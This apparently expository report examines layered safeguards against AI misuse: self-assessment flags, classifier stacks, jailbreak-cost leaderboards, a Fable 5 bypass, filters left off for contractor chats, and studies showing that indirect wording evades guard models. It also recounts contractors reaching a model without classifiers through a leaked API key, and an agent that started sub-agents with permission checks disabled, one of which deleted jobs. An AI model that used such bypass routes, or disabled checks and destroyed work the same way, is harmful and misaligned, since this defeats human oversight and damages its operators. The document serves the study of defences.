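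After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. After the stalker's fifth request, for example, a good assessment might record possible stalking, a high priority, no refusal, and the explanation that the user had gathered details of one private person's home, car and movements.

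This addresses several of the problems with the five-request case. Claude has read all five requests, and its assessment can cover anything that may break Anthropic's usage policy, not only a classifier's four subjects. Like a probe, the assessment reuses computation the model has already done, so it adds only the short instruction and a few tokens of output. Zhang and colleagues also expect the assessments to improve with each new model, since the model that does the work also judges it.

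On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a 1% false-positive rate. The stronger classifier is a language model that follows written instructions and uses more resources. Because it is the reference, these figures measure agreement between two automated systems. Harmful conversations that both miss, such as a stalker's, don't lower the 78% or 94% figures.

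The system has been running since June, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has found large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. They also use it to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. These results are better evidence of its value than the agreement figures, although only Anthropic can confirm them.

Andrew O'Shei, a developer and teacher, doubts that a model can reliably report on itself. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (2026), he points out that a jailbreak that persuades Claude to cooperate is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it. If the stalker had convinced Claude that he was a detective looking for a missing person, Claude might describe the session as a missing-person search. A small separate guard would understand less of the conversation, but the jailbreak wouldn't already have persuaded it.

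O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-checks and limits that no conversation can change. That seems right, though his argument doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A model can go along with a request and still describe it accurately afterwards, and the misuse Anthropic says it found suggests that Claude sometimes does. According to Business Today, Anthropic accepts that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it.

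Self-assessment also covers only one conversation at a time. If the man opened five sessions, Claude would separately assess five questions that each seemed harmless. Its short explanations might still help if another system grouped them by account and found the same woman's name in each, but Claude would have to write them even for conversations that seemed innocent.

### Why it flags and doesn't block

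Users never see Claude's assessments, and a flag leads to further investigation instead of stopping the conversation. One reason is that the assessment comes after the response, so the harmful answer may already have reached the user. Another reason depends on the true rate of harmful conversations, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Suppose that one in 1,000 is harmful and that self-assessment catches 94% of them.

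Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the system would flag 94. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 999. Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

94 / (94 + 999) ≈ 0.086

Only about 8.6% of the flagged conversations would be harmful, so blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt more than ten harmless ones for each harmful one. With the lower detection rate of 78%, the harmful share would be about 7.2%.

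The result depends mostly on how common harm is, as the next table shows for a system that catches 94% with 1% false positives.

| Harmful conversations | Correct flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 990 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 999 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.4 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the reported rate, for nine out of ten flags to be correct. Anthropic's real-time classifiers come closer. In its shadow test, the probe-based system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic in total. These classifiers are more selective partly because they cover a few narrow subjects, whereas self-assessment has to recognise almost any kind of harm.

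A precision of 8.6% is workable for review. Reviewers would read about 12 flagged conversations on average to find a harmful one, compared with 1,000 without flags, and the priority score lets them start with the most urgent cases. Still, at five minutes each, the 1,093 flagged conversations would take about 91 hours to read, and a popular service may handle many times 100,000 conversations a day.

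Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than one, but false flags can also repeat, because the same subject keeps causing the same mistake. A crime novelist might get one every day, whereas if errors were independent, a harmless account would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting false flags on three particular conversations in a row. A user who carefully splits harmful work across conversations may never be flagged. Catching that user means comparing conversations that nobody had reason to flag, which again requires storing them.

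## Do several imperfect layers add up to a strong one?

Every safeguard described so far misses some misuse, but developers argue that the layers work as a set. Anthropic says that none of Fable 5's safety mechanisms is a perfect defence on its own, and that together they make the model "very difficult to misuse". How much this defence in depth helps depends on whether the layers make different mistakes.

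### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose a model's trained refusals miss 10% of harmful requests, an output classifier misses 20% and an input classifier misses 30%. If the misses are independent, so that getting past one layer makes a request no more likely to get past another, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006

If three mediocre filters failed independently, only 0.6% of harmful requests would succeed. But if every request that gets past the best filter also gets past the other two, 10% succeed and the two weaker filters add nothing.

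A small overlap in what the layers miss is enough to remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose 5% of harmful requests are disguised so well that no layer recognises them, and the layers miss the rest independently, with each layer's overall miss rate unchanged. About 5.2% of harmful requests then get through, almost nine times as many as if all misses were independent. Improving the layers on the other 95% could reduce this only to 5%.

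Harmless requests also have to pass every layer, so false alarms accumulate. The table uses assumed false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for the same three layers.

| How the layers' mistakes relate | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in common | 0% | 6% |
| Independent mistakes | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Complete overlap | 10% | 3% |

If the layers never block the same requests, their false-alarm rates add up, but if they overlap completely, the stack blocks only what its strictest layer would block alone. A layer that largely duplicates another therefore adds few false alarms and little protection, which may be one reason nobody removes it.

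Whether a third layer is worth having also depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, the layers' mistakes are independent, and a company adds the layer that misses 30% and wrongly flags 3% last. Out of 100,000 requests that the company receives, this layer would stop one or two harmful ones and block about 2,900 harmless ones that the other layers would have let through. That might be acceptable for requests about nerve agents but clearly not for requests to write rude emails. False flags do less harm if they lead to a second check or a weaker model instead of a refusal.

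These sums assume that any layer can block a request on its own. In a cascade, both stages must flag a request before the system acts, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Two stages that independently miss 10% and 20% would together miss 28%, which is why designers make the first stage very sensitive. Anthropic also uses a two-stage system to monitor its own staff's agents. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the correct flags. A company that counts each stage of a cascade as a separate layer overstates the depth of its defences.

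Attackers can also try more than once. At a miss rate of 0.6%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45% chance of at least one success. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 6%. Limiting attempts can therefore protect more than a modest improvement in any single filter, at least until the attacker opens another account.

### Why chat-era layers can fail together

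Developers often use related examples for refusal training, input classifiers and output classifiers, and sometimes train one layer on the verdicts of another. Anthropic trained its probe partly on the scores of an earlier text classifier, so the probe may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes. If the examples leave out a certain kind of request, every layer trained on them may miss it.

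The layers may also check for the same list of harms. If an input classifier and an output classifier both look only for biological weapons and hacking, neither will flag a man who is tracking his former partner. Adding a third classifier with the same list wouldn't change that, however accurate it was.

Finally, the layers often read the same text. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack whose output classifier reads only the model's answer, because if it also read the user's message, the same trick might get past both it and the input classifier. Anthropic's later exchange classifier reads both the message and the answer. A classifier with more context makes fewer mistakes, but it is more likely to share the mistakes of other layers that read the same words.

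In agent products, the wording of a harmful request may contain no sign of harm. Suppose a thief logs in to a company's account and asks its agent to export the customer list to a spreadsheet. The request is ordinary, the model has no reason to refuse, and the agent ends by reporting that the spreadsheet is ready. Three layers that check text would all let this through, whatever their average accuracy on harmful requests.

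A limit of 200 exported records a day would stop most of that theft whatever the thief typed. Restricting an agent's tools, verifying customers and comparing activity across weeks work differently from the chat-era filters because they use facts that aren't in the conversation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, says Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts and keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

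Activation classifiers make somewhat different mistakes from text classifiers, but they read internal states that the model computes from the same conversation, so they are no better than text classifiers at determining whether the thief is an employee.

Account monitoring isn't automatically independent either. If reviewers look only at activity that a classifier has flagged, they also miss everything the classifier missed. To add much, monitoring has to cover some unflagged activity too.

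### What tests of whole stacks have found

Companies don't let outsiders examine the individual layers of their defences, so McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit FAR.AI, built an open version. They placed input and output classifiers around Qwen3-14B, a model anyone can download, and kept each classifier smaller than that model, as a company trying to limit costs would. They then ran three known types of automated attack and counted an attack as successful only when a judge model gave the answer the highest harm score.

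Many stacks of ready-made guard models did poorly, and most did worse on the more dangerous requests. Google's ShieldGemma was the best of these guards overall, but Gemma 2, the general-purpose model Google built it from, did better when given instructions and a few examples. With this classifier in place, none of the attacks succeeded on ClearHarm, a collection of requests that have no innocent use.

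The researchers had set every stack to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they describe as impractically high for most applications. An agent whose work triggered 20 independent checks at that rate would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm. The 0% result therefore shows roughly what classifiers can do when usefulness hardly matters.

An attack designed against the whole stack then succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. A stack's score against ready-made attacks can therefore badly overstate how well it will do against people who adapt their attacks to it.

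In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four commercial models with their safeguards on, using the same attacks under the same conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts and looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It then estimated how much someone using its software would have to spend to find one.

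| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The gap is large enough that even a lot of measurement error wouldn't erase it. We can't tell from it which layer made the difference, because the four companies differ in refusal training as well as classifiers. FAR.AI credits the best results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and says every weakness it found has a known remedy that another developer already uses.

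FAR.AI is cautious about results at the other end of the scale. Its researchers withheld some attacks, and the prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert's involvement increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), presents the test as a minimum that doesn't guarantee security, though failing it means that known attacks work.

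Layered defences can withstand a large automated search and still fail against a few skilled people. FAR.AI's software found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute, which had much better access, had found several before launch.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's researcher Xander Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for the newer one. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement and adds that every system tested remained vulnerable.

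Davies calls time a rough measure. Seven hours is less than a working day for a specialist team, but it is a much bigger obstacle for a novice whose account may be closed after a few suspicious requests.

He attributes the gain to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition that the Institute ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The R² value, which measures how well one quantity predicts another on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.097. This gives companies little support for dropping the outer layers in the hope that the next model will be clever enough to protect itself.

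The investment also went to only a few subjects. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. An agent built on such a model could be well defended against requests for a pathogen but only barely against requests to harass someone, even though its maker would describe a single set of defences.

These improvements may not last. In February 2026 the Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Two months earlier, Davies had said that he expected attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improved, and that developers were a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

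### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic expected someone to get past Fable 5's safeguards eventually. It aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that succeeded. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

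The export controls of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It emerged that the Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's description of the problem changed slightly as it learned more. In its statement on the day, Anthropic described a small number of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

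Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5 and had reached only the safety margin.

This is a reasonable argument about harm, because the bypass gave an attacker very little if a cheaper model would have produced the same code without one. But Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and interpreted the results while its most capable product was off the market. Its posts are also the source for nearly all the technical details here.

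The argument also concerns what the bypass unlocked more than how well the layers back each other up. Within the safety margin, they may barely back each other up at all. A model trained to help with legitimate security work would not be expected to refuse a request that looks like routine defence, so the classifier was probably the only layer blocking it. For the dangerous requests beyond the margin, refusal training backs up the classifier, and Anthropic says that none of the jailbreaks reported by then had reached those requests.

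Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the information produced may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also increased false alarms, as expected when another layer is added.

Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation praised both the earlier safeguards and the changed ones. If that is accurate, government testers thought highly of the earlier safeguards, which had worried the government enough to restrict the model. The two judgments could both be right, because layered defences that are strong overall can still have a narrow gap.

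The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first of these. The draft would improve on the arithmetic above, which counts a leaked debugging tip and a leaked attack plan as one miss each. However, the companies writing the scale also sell the models it will be used on.

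Researchers outside Anthropic have since added some evidence. Besides FAR.AI's July result, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and found that both models resisted most of them. Most of the failures came from attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

Anthropic has also opened a programme for security researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Outside help seems necessary. Reading the company's August risk report, thezvi was struck by how much better AISI was at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

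### Layers that were switched off

All these tests examined safeguards that were running. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that some of its own had been off for almost a year.

Anthropic pays people through outside companies to chat with its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. In May 2025 it began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from these human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing Anthropic's risk report, puts that traffic at 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people over eleven months.

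The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking. It also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. On this traffic, one setting disabled both the real-time classifier and the later review, which a diagram of the stack would have shown as two layers.

The hiring process didn't make up for the gap either. The outside companies vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those companies couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated people it worries about. It says that before April 2026, someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have got a job at one of them.

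Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent for misuse. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual use and no clearly concerning misuse.

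That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the review relied on another automated reader of the same text. Anthropic also points out that most of the conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would probably take many exchanges. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Even so, it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely.

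A gap in coverage can easily matter more than the quality of the layers. Suppose a stack misses 0.6% of harmful requests where it runs, but 2% of harmful requests arrive by a route where it doesn't. The overall miss rate is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.006 ≈ 0.026

That is more than four times as high, and a better classifier would barely change it. The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes attackers don't look for the unprotected route. thezvi remarks that someone who claims to have got round the classifiers may have found a path that never went through them.

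A few contractors found such a path by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of it through an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

Partial coverage can still be useful if everyone knows it is partial. Anthropic's offline monitoring of its own staff's agents samples 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. At 0.2%, a single harmful action has a 99.8% chance of not being sampled, but if the same behaviour occurred 1,000 times, there would be about an 86% chance of sampling at least one instance.

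In another incident, which wasn't misuse because nobody intended harm, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks disabled, and those agents were also outside the monitoring system. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Permission checks and monitoring work differently, so in theory they should rarely fail together, but the same neglected setup left the agents without either. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters.

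## Are these parts kept because they work or because they were already there?

For eleven months, a software setting kept Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers from running on its conversations with paid contractors, and a later review of that traffic found no clearly concerning misuse. This is weak evidence that the classifiers were unnecessary, because the contractors were there to chat and rate answers, and presumably few of them wanted a weapon. Agent products contain many parts that developers first built for chatbots, and such a part can survive for years either because it stops misuse or because nobody has tried removing it.

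### The case for inertia

The most direct criticism comes from Slava Dubrov's *The Guardians* (2026), which argues that most of the guardrails companies shipped in 2024 were not adapted when developers gave models shells, files and the authority to act. Those guardrails checked the text going into and coming out of a single model call. Dubrov cites six security incidents from 2025 and 2026, none of which triggered a content filter.

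| Incident | What went wrong | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | An email contained instructions that made Copilot send private data to an attacker | Prompt injection |
| Amazon Q Developer | An attacker slipped a destructive prompt into an official release, and a syntax error kept it from running | Tampered software with injected instructions |
| Azure MCP Server | A server that supplies tools to agents didn't check who was connecting | Missing authentication |
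| Claude Code | Settings files in a downloaded project could run commands before the user agreed to trust it | Software flaw |
| Axios | A hijacked account published versions of a popular code library that installed a remote-access program | Tampered software |
| Trivy | An attacker redirected a security scanner's version labels to code that stole passwords | Tampered software |

Security researchers have made similar points. Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point reported the Claude Code flaw, and Dubrov quotes the company as saying that traditional defences against prompt injection "provide zero protection" in this case, because the attacker's code runs before the model is called. He also cites Simon Willison's 2025 warning about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages externally. An attacker can trick such an agent into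 leaking data even when no single text in the session looks harmful.

Academics who build guards for agents usually begin with a similar complaint. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes guard models like Llama Guard as limited to static content moderation and poor at handling the risks of tool calls. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) make a more damaging criticism. Security researchers recommend stacking safeguards on the assumption that they fail on different inputs, but Alotaibi and Ahmed say that those researchers had never measured this for any pair. Their criticism also applies to misuse, which Dubrov's incidents mostly don't involve.

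### What the incidents leave out

No user asked an agent to do harm in any of the six incidents. Two involved injected instructions, and the other four involved flaws or tampering in ordinary software. In the Azure case, the attacker could reach the tool directly, without going through a model. Misuse filters didn't stop these attacks because they weren't designed to. The filter that failed in EchoLeak was Microsoft's prompt injection filter, and the email got past it by reading like a message to a human colleague.

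The incidents do count against relying on a content filter alone to protect an agent, which is mostly what Dubrov is arguing. He calls content filters "cheap and worth buying off the shelf" but thinks most of the budget should go to permissions, sandboxes and similar controls.

People who keep the filters also argue that much misuse still comes as plain requests. This is hard to check because no company publishes the proportion, but chat guards do recognise plain requests. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, all three chat guards beat every agent guard on openly malicious agent tasks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo, with about one false alarm in ten harmless cases on both. It concludes that buyers learn nothing from the name "guardrail" and should judge a product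 only by its measured performance on their own kind of violation.

Filters are cheap for short chats but can cost much more for agents. Dubrov gives the price of Amazon's Bedrock content filters as $0.15 per 1,000 text units, each of up to 1,000 characters. A short question and a short answer use two units, which cost $0.0003. If an agent makes 200 requests, each carrying 50,000 characters of history, and the filter reads all of it every time, it uses 10,000 units, which cost $1.50, or 5,000 times as much. Checking only the new text would reduce the cost, but the filter would lose the context.

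Another reply is that a filter can be useful without stopping an attacker. OpenAI says it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" for people seeking help with biological weapons. Like Anthropic, it worries less about one answer slipping through, since such a person would need help at many steps. If, for example, a project needed 20 separate pieces of help and the safeguards stopped seven attempts in ten, the person would need about 67 attempts, and the 47 blocked ones would give account reviewers many chances to spot them. This argument is weaker for hacking with an agent, where one successful session may complete many steps.

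In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, security engineer Jeff Crume accepts that attackers will keep finding ways round the safeguards. "I think we're fighting a losing battle and always will be," he says, but he still thinks the battle is worth fighting.

Critics of the old guards also keep building similar ones. Chen and colleagues object to guards that can only allow or block and leave every hard case to the user, but their own system is still a lightweight guard outside the model, with "ask" as a third option. Users approved 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, which made the prompts close to a formality, and in 2026 Anthropic built classifiers to take over some of the decisions. Chatbots never had this problem, so habit probably doesn't explain the choice of a classifier. However, these classifiers replace the user's approval, so they protect users more than they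 restrain them.

### Reasons to keep a filter that does nothing

Even a useless filter can last if it's on by default. Azure's content filters run unless the customer changes them, and OpenAI's moderation guardrail checks all thirteen categories unless a developer picks some. Defaults can also leave protections missing. Red Hat finds that many companies skip basic hardening of the servers under their agents because the default settings work and "configurations often go unquestioned". One of those defaults gives each agent a token for the cluster of machines it runs on. Most agents don't need it, and an attacker who takes over an agent could use it to reach other systems.

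Red Hat's laptop agent team questioned a default when it switched off the four Llama Guard categories that kept blocking its work. The other ten caused no trouble, so the team had no reason to ask whether they caught anything. This is one case, but the pattern is probably common.

Purchasing may have a similar effect. Companies rarely publish their procurement checklists, so the evidence is indirect. Dubrov lists seven content-filter products, from Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others, and describes a mature market with converging designs. He expects any AI system diagram drawn in 2026 to include one. A security team can buy a filter and record the risk as addressed, but nearly all the other measures he lists are engineering work the team has to do itself.

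Not all security standards emphasise filters. By Dubrov's count, content filters mainly address about two of the ten risks in OWASP's list for agentic applications. A buyer following a checklist based on that list would focus on permissions, identity checks and control over software suppliers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the chat-era parts more official support. Model developers can sign this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse certain requests as examples of safety measures. A signatory that dropped its filters might have to justify the decision to a regulator, while one with a weak filter could at least cite it. But these are only examples on a list that also includes staged access and techniques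 for making agents safer, and the code calls for measures that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks.

Benchmarks can also make a redundant filter look good. Karne (2026) points out in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that developers score monitors on how many harmful prompts they flag, whether or not the main model would have answered them. A filter could therefore get an excellent score by flagging only requests that the model always refuses.

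Finally, whoever removes a safeguard may be blamed for what happens next. If a company drops a filter and its agent then helps with a crime, the decision to criticise is obvious, whereas keeping a useless filter causes thousands of users a little trouble each. Crume says AI companies expect "pushback" if they leave safeguards out and see safeguards as necessary for staying in business. They have reason to think so, because the US government restricted Fable 5 after researchers got round its safeguards, while false alarms on ordinary work led to customer complaints but no suspension.

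These pressures would keep a filter in place whether or not it worked, so they don't prove that it is useless. The evidence has to come from how companies treat the parts and what the parts catch.

| Observation | If the part earns its place | If it stays through habit |
|---|---|---|
| How often its developer retrains it | After new attacks and new models | Rarely |
| Whether its developer ever retires it | When something else does the job better | Never |
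| What it catches by itself | Requests that the other layers would let through | Mostly requests that the model refuses anyway |
| What happens without it | More misuse succeeds | Nothing, even after other layers change |

### Retraining and retirement

The largest developers keep retraining their classifiers, and OpenAI retrains its activation classifiers for each model. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers and offline checks, to "decorrelate" the safeguards, or make them less likely to share mistakes. This effort suggests that OpenAI doesn't keep these parts merely out of habit. However, it doesn't report whether the separation worked. Retraining doesn't always bring improvement either. OpenAI says its reasoning monitor performed about as well in offline tests as it had for GPT-5.5.

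Examples of retired safeguards are harder to find. OpenAI has retired tests, but it has announced no similar retirement of a misuse safeguard. It stopped using two older prompt injection evaluations, Connectors and Search and Function-Calling, because recent models had saturated them, meaning scores were too close to perfect to be informative. Its older standard safety evaluations had also become fairly saturated, so it introduced harder ones based on real conversations.

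OpenAI still runs its older topic classifiers alongside the activation classifiers. Users would never notice if the older ones flagged only what the newer ones already flag. OpenAI could check for this by counting the flags that only the older classifiers raise, but it hasn't published such a count.

Developers do replace designs. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange, and OpenAI moved from plain refusals to safe completion. In both cases, the new design does the same job as the old one.

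It would make sense to retire a filter if the model resisted misuse just as well without it. OpenAI's models may be close to that point on one narrow problem. Astra scored 99.99% on a test in which users try to override a developer's instructions. It is much less reliable against cybersecurity jailbreaks, so a classifier is still useful there.

### Requests the model would have answered

Karne ran the most direct public test of what a filter adds. He took 647 harmful requests from three collections and prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of each. Two language models and two human annotators checked that the versions kept the same aim. Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

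The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Many of the answers to softer wording were still harmful. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer. For 297 of those, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer.

Karne then ran guard models on the same requests, with each guard set to flag 1% of a large sample of harmless chats. The table converts his percentages into approximate numbers of flagged requests.

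| Guard | Direct wording: flagged of 576 the model refused | Direct wording: flagged of 71 it answered | Indirect wording: flagged of 307 the model refused | Indirect wording: flagged of 340 it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 478 | 25 | 80 | 14 |
| Qwen3Guard | 524 | 49 | 169 | 88 |
| WildGuard | 513 | 52 | 193 | 160 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 449 | 28 | 193 | 187 |

With direct wording, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 500 requests, which would be a strong benchmark result. But the model would have refused about 95% of them anyway, so the guard stopped only around 25 more. With indirect wording, it caught only 14 of the 340 requests that the model answered. That is close to what we would expect if companies kept guards out of inertia. But gpt-oss-safeguard caught 187 of the same 340, more than half, so a company could get a lot of extra protection or almost none depending on which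 guard it installed.

Karne traced the overlap to a cause inside the models. Both the main model and the guards treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so both treat a softer version of a request as less harmful. To test this, he measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activations differ between an indirect request and its blunt version, then added that difference while the guard read an indirect request. With the text unchanged, the guard flagged all of the requests that the main model answers, up from 26%.

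Adding more monitors didn't help much. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, down from 153, but raised false alarms from 1% to 1.8%. When Karne allowed gpt-oss-safeguard the same 1.8% rate, it missed 116 on its own. All seven monitors together, held to 1% false alarms, missed 184, more than the best one missed alone.

Retraining helped far more. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of each harmful request, it caught 98% of the harmful requests that the model answers, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests written at the same three levels of directness reduced the false alarms and still left the catch rate at 89%. Developers have long used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to prevent over-blocking, but here the ones taken from a standard over-refusal test made the guard discount indirect phrasing and eliminated its gains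 on other test collections.

Karne's study is limited evidence about agent products because he tested single chat requests on open models. He had the softer versions of the requests written for the experiment, so the results don't show how real users phrase things. The monitors he tested didn't include Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers. But any company could repeat the test on its own traffic by giving the flagged requests to its model without the filter, in a closed environment, and counting how many the model answers.

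### Removing a layer

OpenAI publishes something close to a removal test, though it describes this as a service to defenders. Daybreak Blue greatly increases Astra's success at writing exploit code, and OpenAI reports a similar jump on simulated attacks, from 7.4% to 76.9%. Together, the safeguards block a great deal of what the model could otherwise do. But the test consists of legitimate security work, so it doesn't measure how much misuse they stop.

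These figures also don't separate the model's refusals from the classifiers' blocks. OpenAI could probably separate them, because it gives outside testers feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of its safeguards, but it hasn't published a breakdown.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a stack layer by layer, using older open models and seven safeguards. The guard model provided most of the protection, and five of the other six safeguards made no difference that the experiment could detect. False refusals built up faster than separate tests of each safeguard had suggested. A company could reasonably remove five layers based on these results, but the guard model did noticeably worse against a second type of attack, and they conclude that a layer's strength depends on the stack, the attacker and the model together.

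Removing a layer and seeing no change can also mislead because another layer may provide the same protection. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own standing instructions and keep a change if it improves their test scores. In one experiment, an agent's notes contained passwords belonging to several people, and four written rules told it in different ways to use only the right person's. For the main model in the study, either of two of those rules was enough on its own, so removing just one of the two would not show that it worked.

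Deleting a rule caused new harm in 1.6% of tasks when a sufficient rule remained, and in 42.2% when the deletion left the agent unprotected. Checking four tasks would reveal the 1.6% effect only about 6% of the time. In one run, the agent lost three rules in a row without the checks detecting any new harm. It then misused passwords in 2.5% of tasks with its original model and in 57.5% with a weaker one.

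So and colleagues tested written rules against an agent's own mistakes, so their percentages don't apply to classifiers that stop malicious users. The mechanism should still apply. When two layers block the same requests, removing one has no visible effect until something weakens the other. Karne's claim that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing is true only while the model keeps refusing. Agent products often change models, and fallback can switch them mid-conversation.

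A fair removal test would therefore use several main models and also remove layers in combination. In a study by So and colleagues, auditing an agent with each remaining rule removed in turn preserved its reserve of protection. Running more tasks was no substitute for this audit. When a safeguard reduced task success by about 15 percentage points, agents that judged changes on 20 tasks stayed protected in all six runs, while agents that used 40 tasks lost their protection in all six. The larger test was better at detecting how much easier the work became without the safeguard. A company that judges its filters mainly by user complaints and completed tasks could lose protection in the same way.

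### The newer controls under the same tests

Dubrov and others want companies to spend more on controls that check actions, but those controls need testing too. In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, checking tool calls and letting the agent revise its plan eliminated unsafe actions with healthcare data, but only reduced them from 21.5% to 16.5% in system administration. For financial transactions, unsafe actions rose from 4.5% with no check to 6.5% with the text-only check, although a difference that small could be chance.

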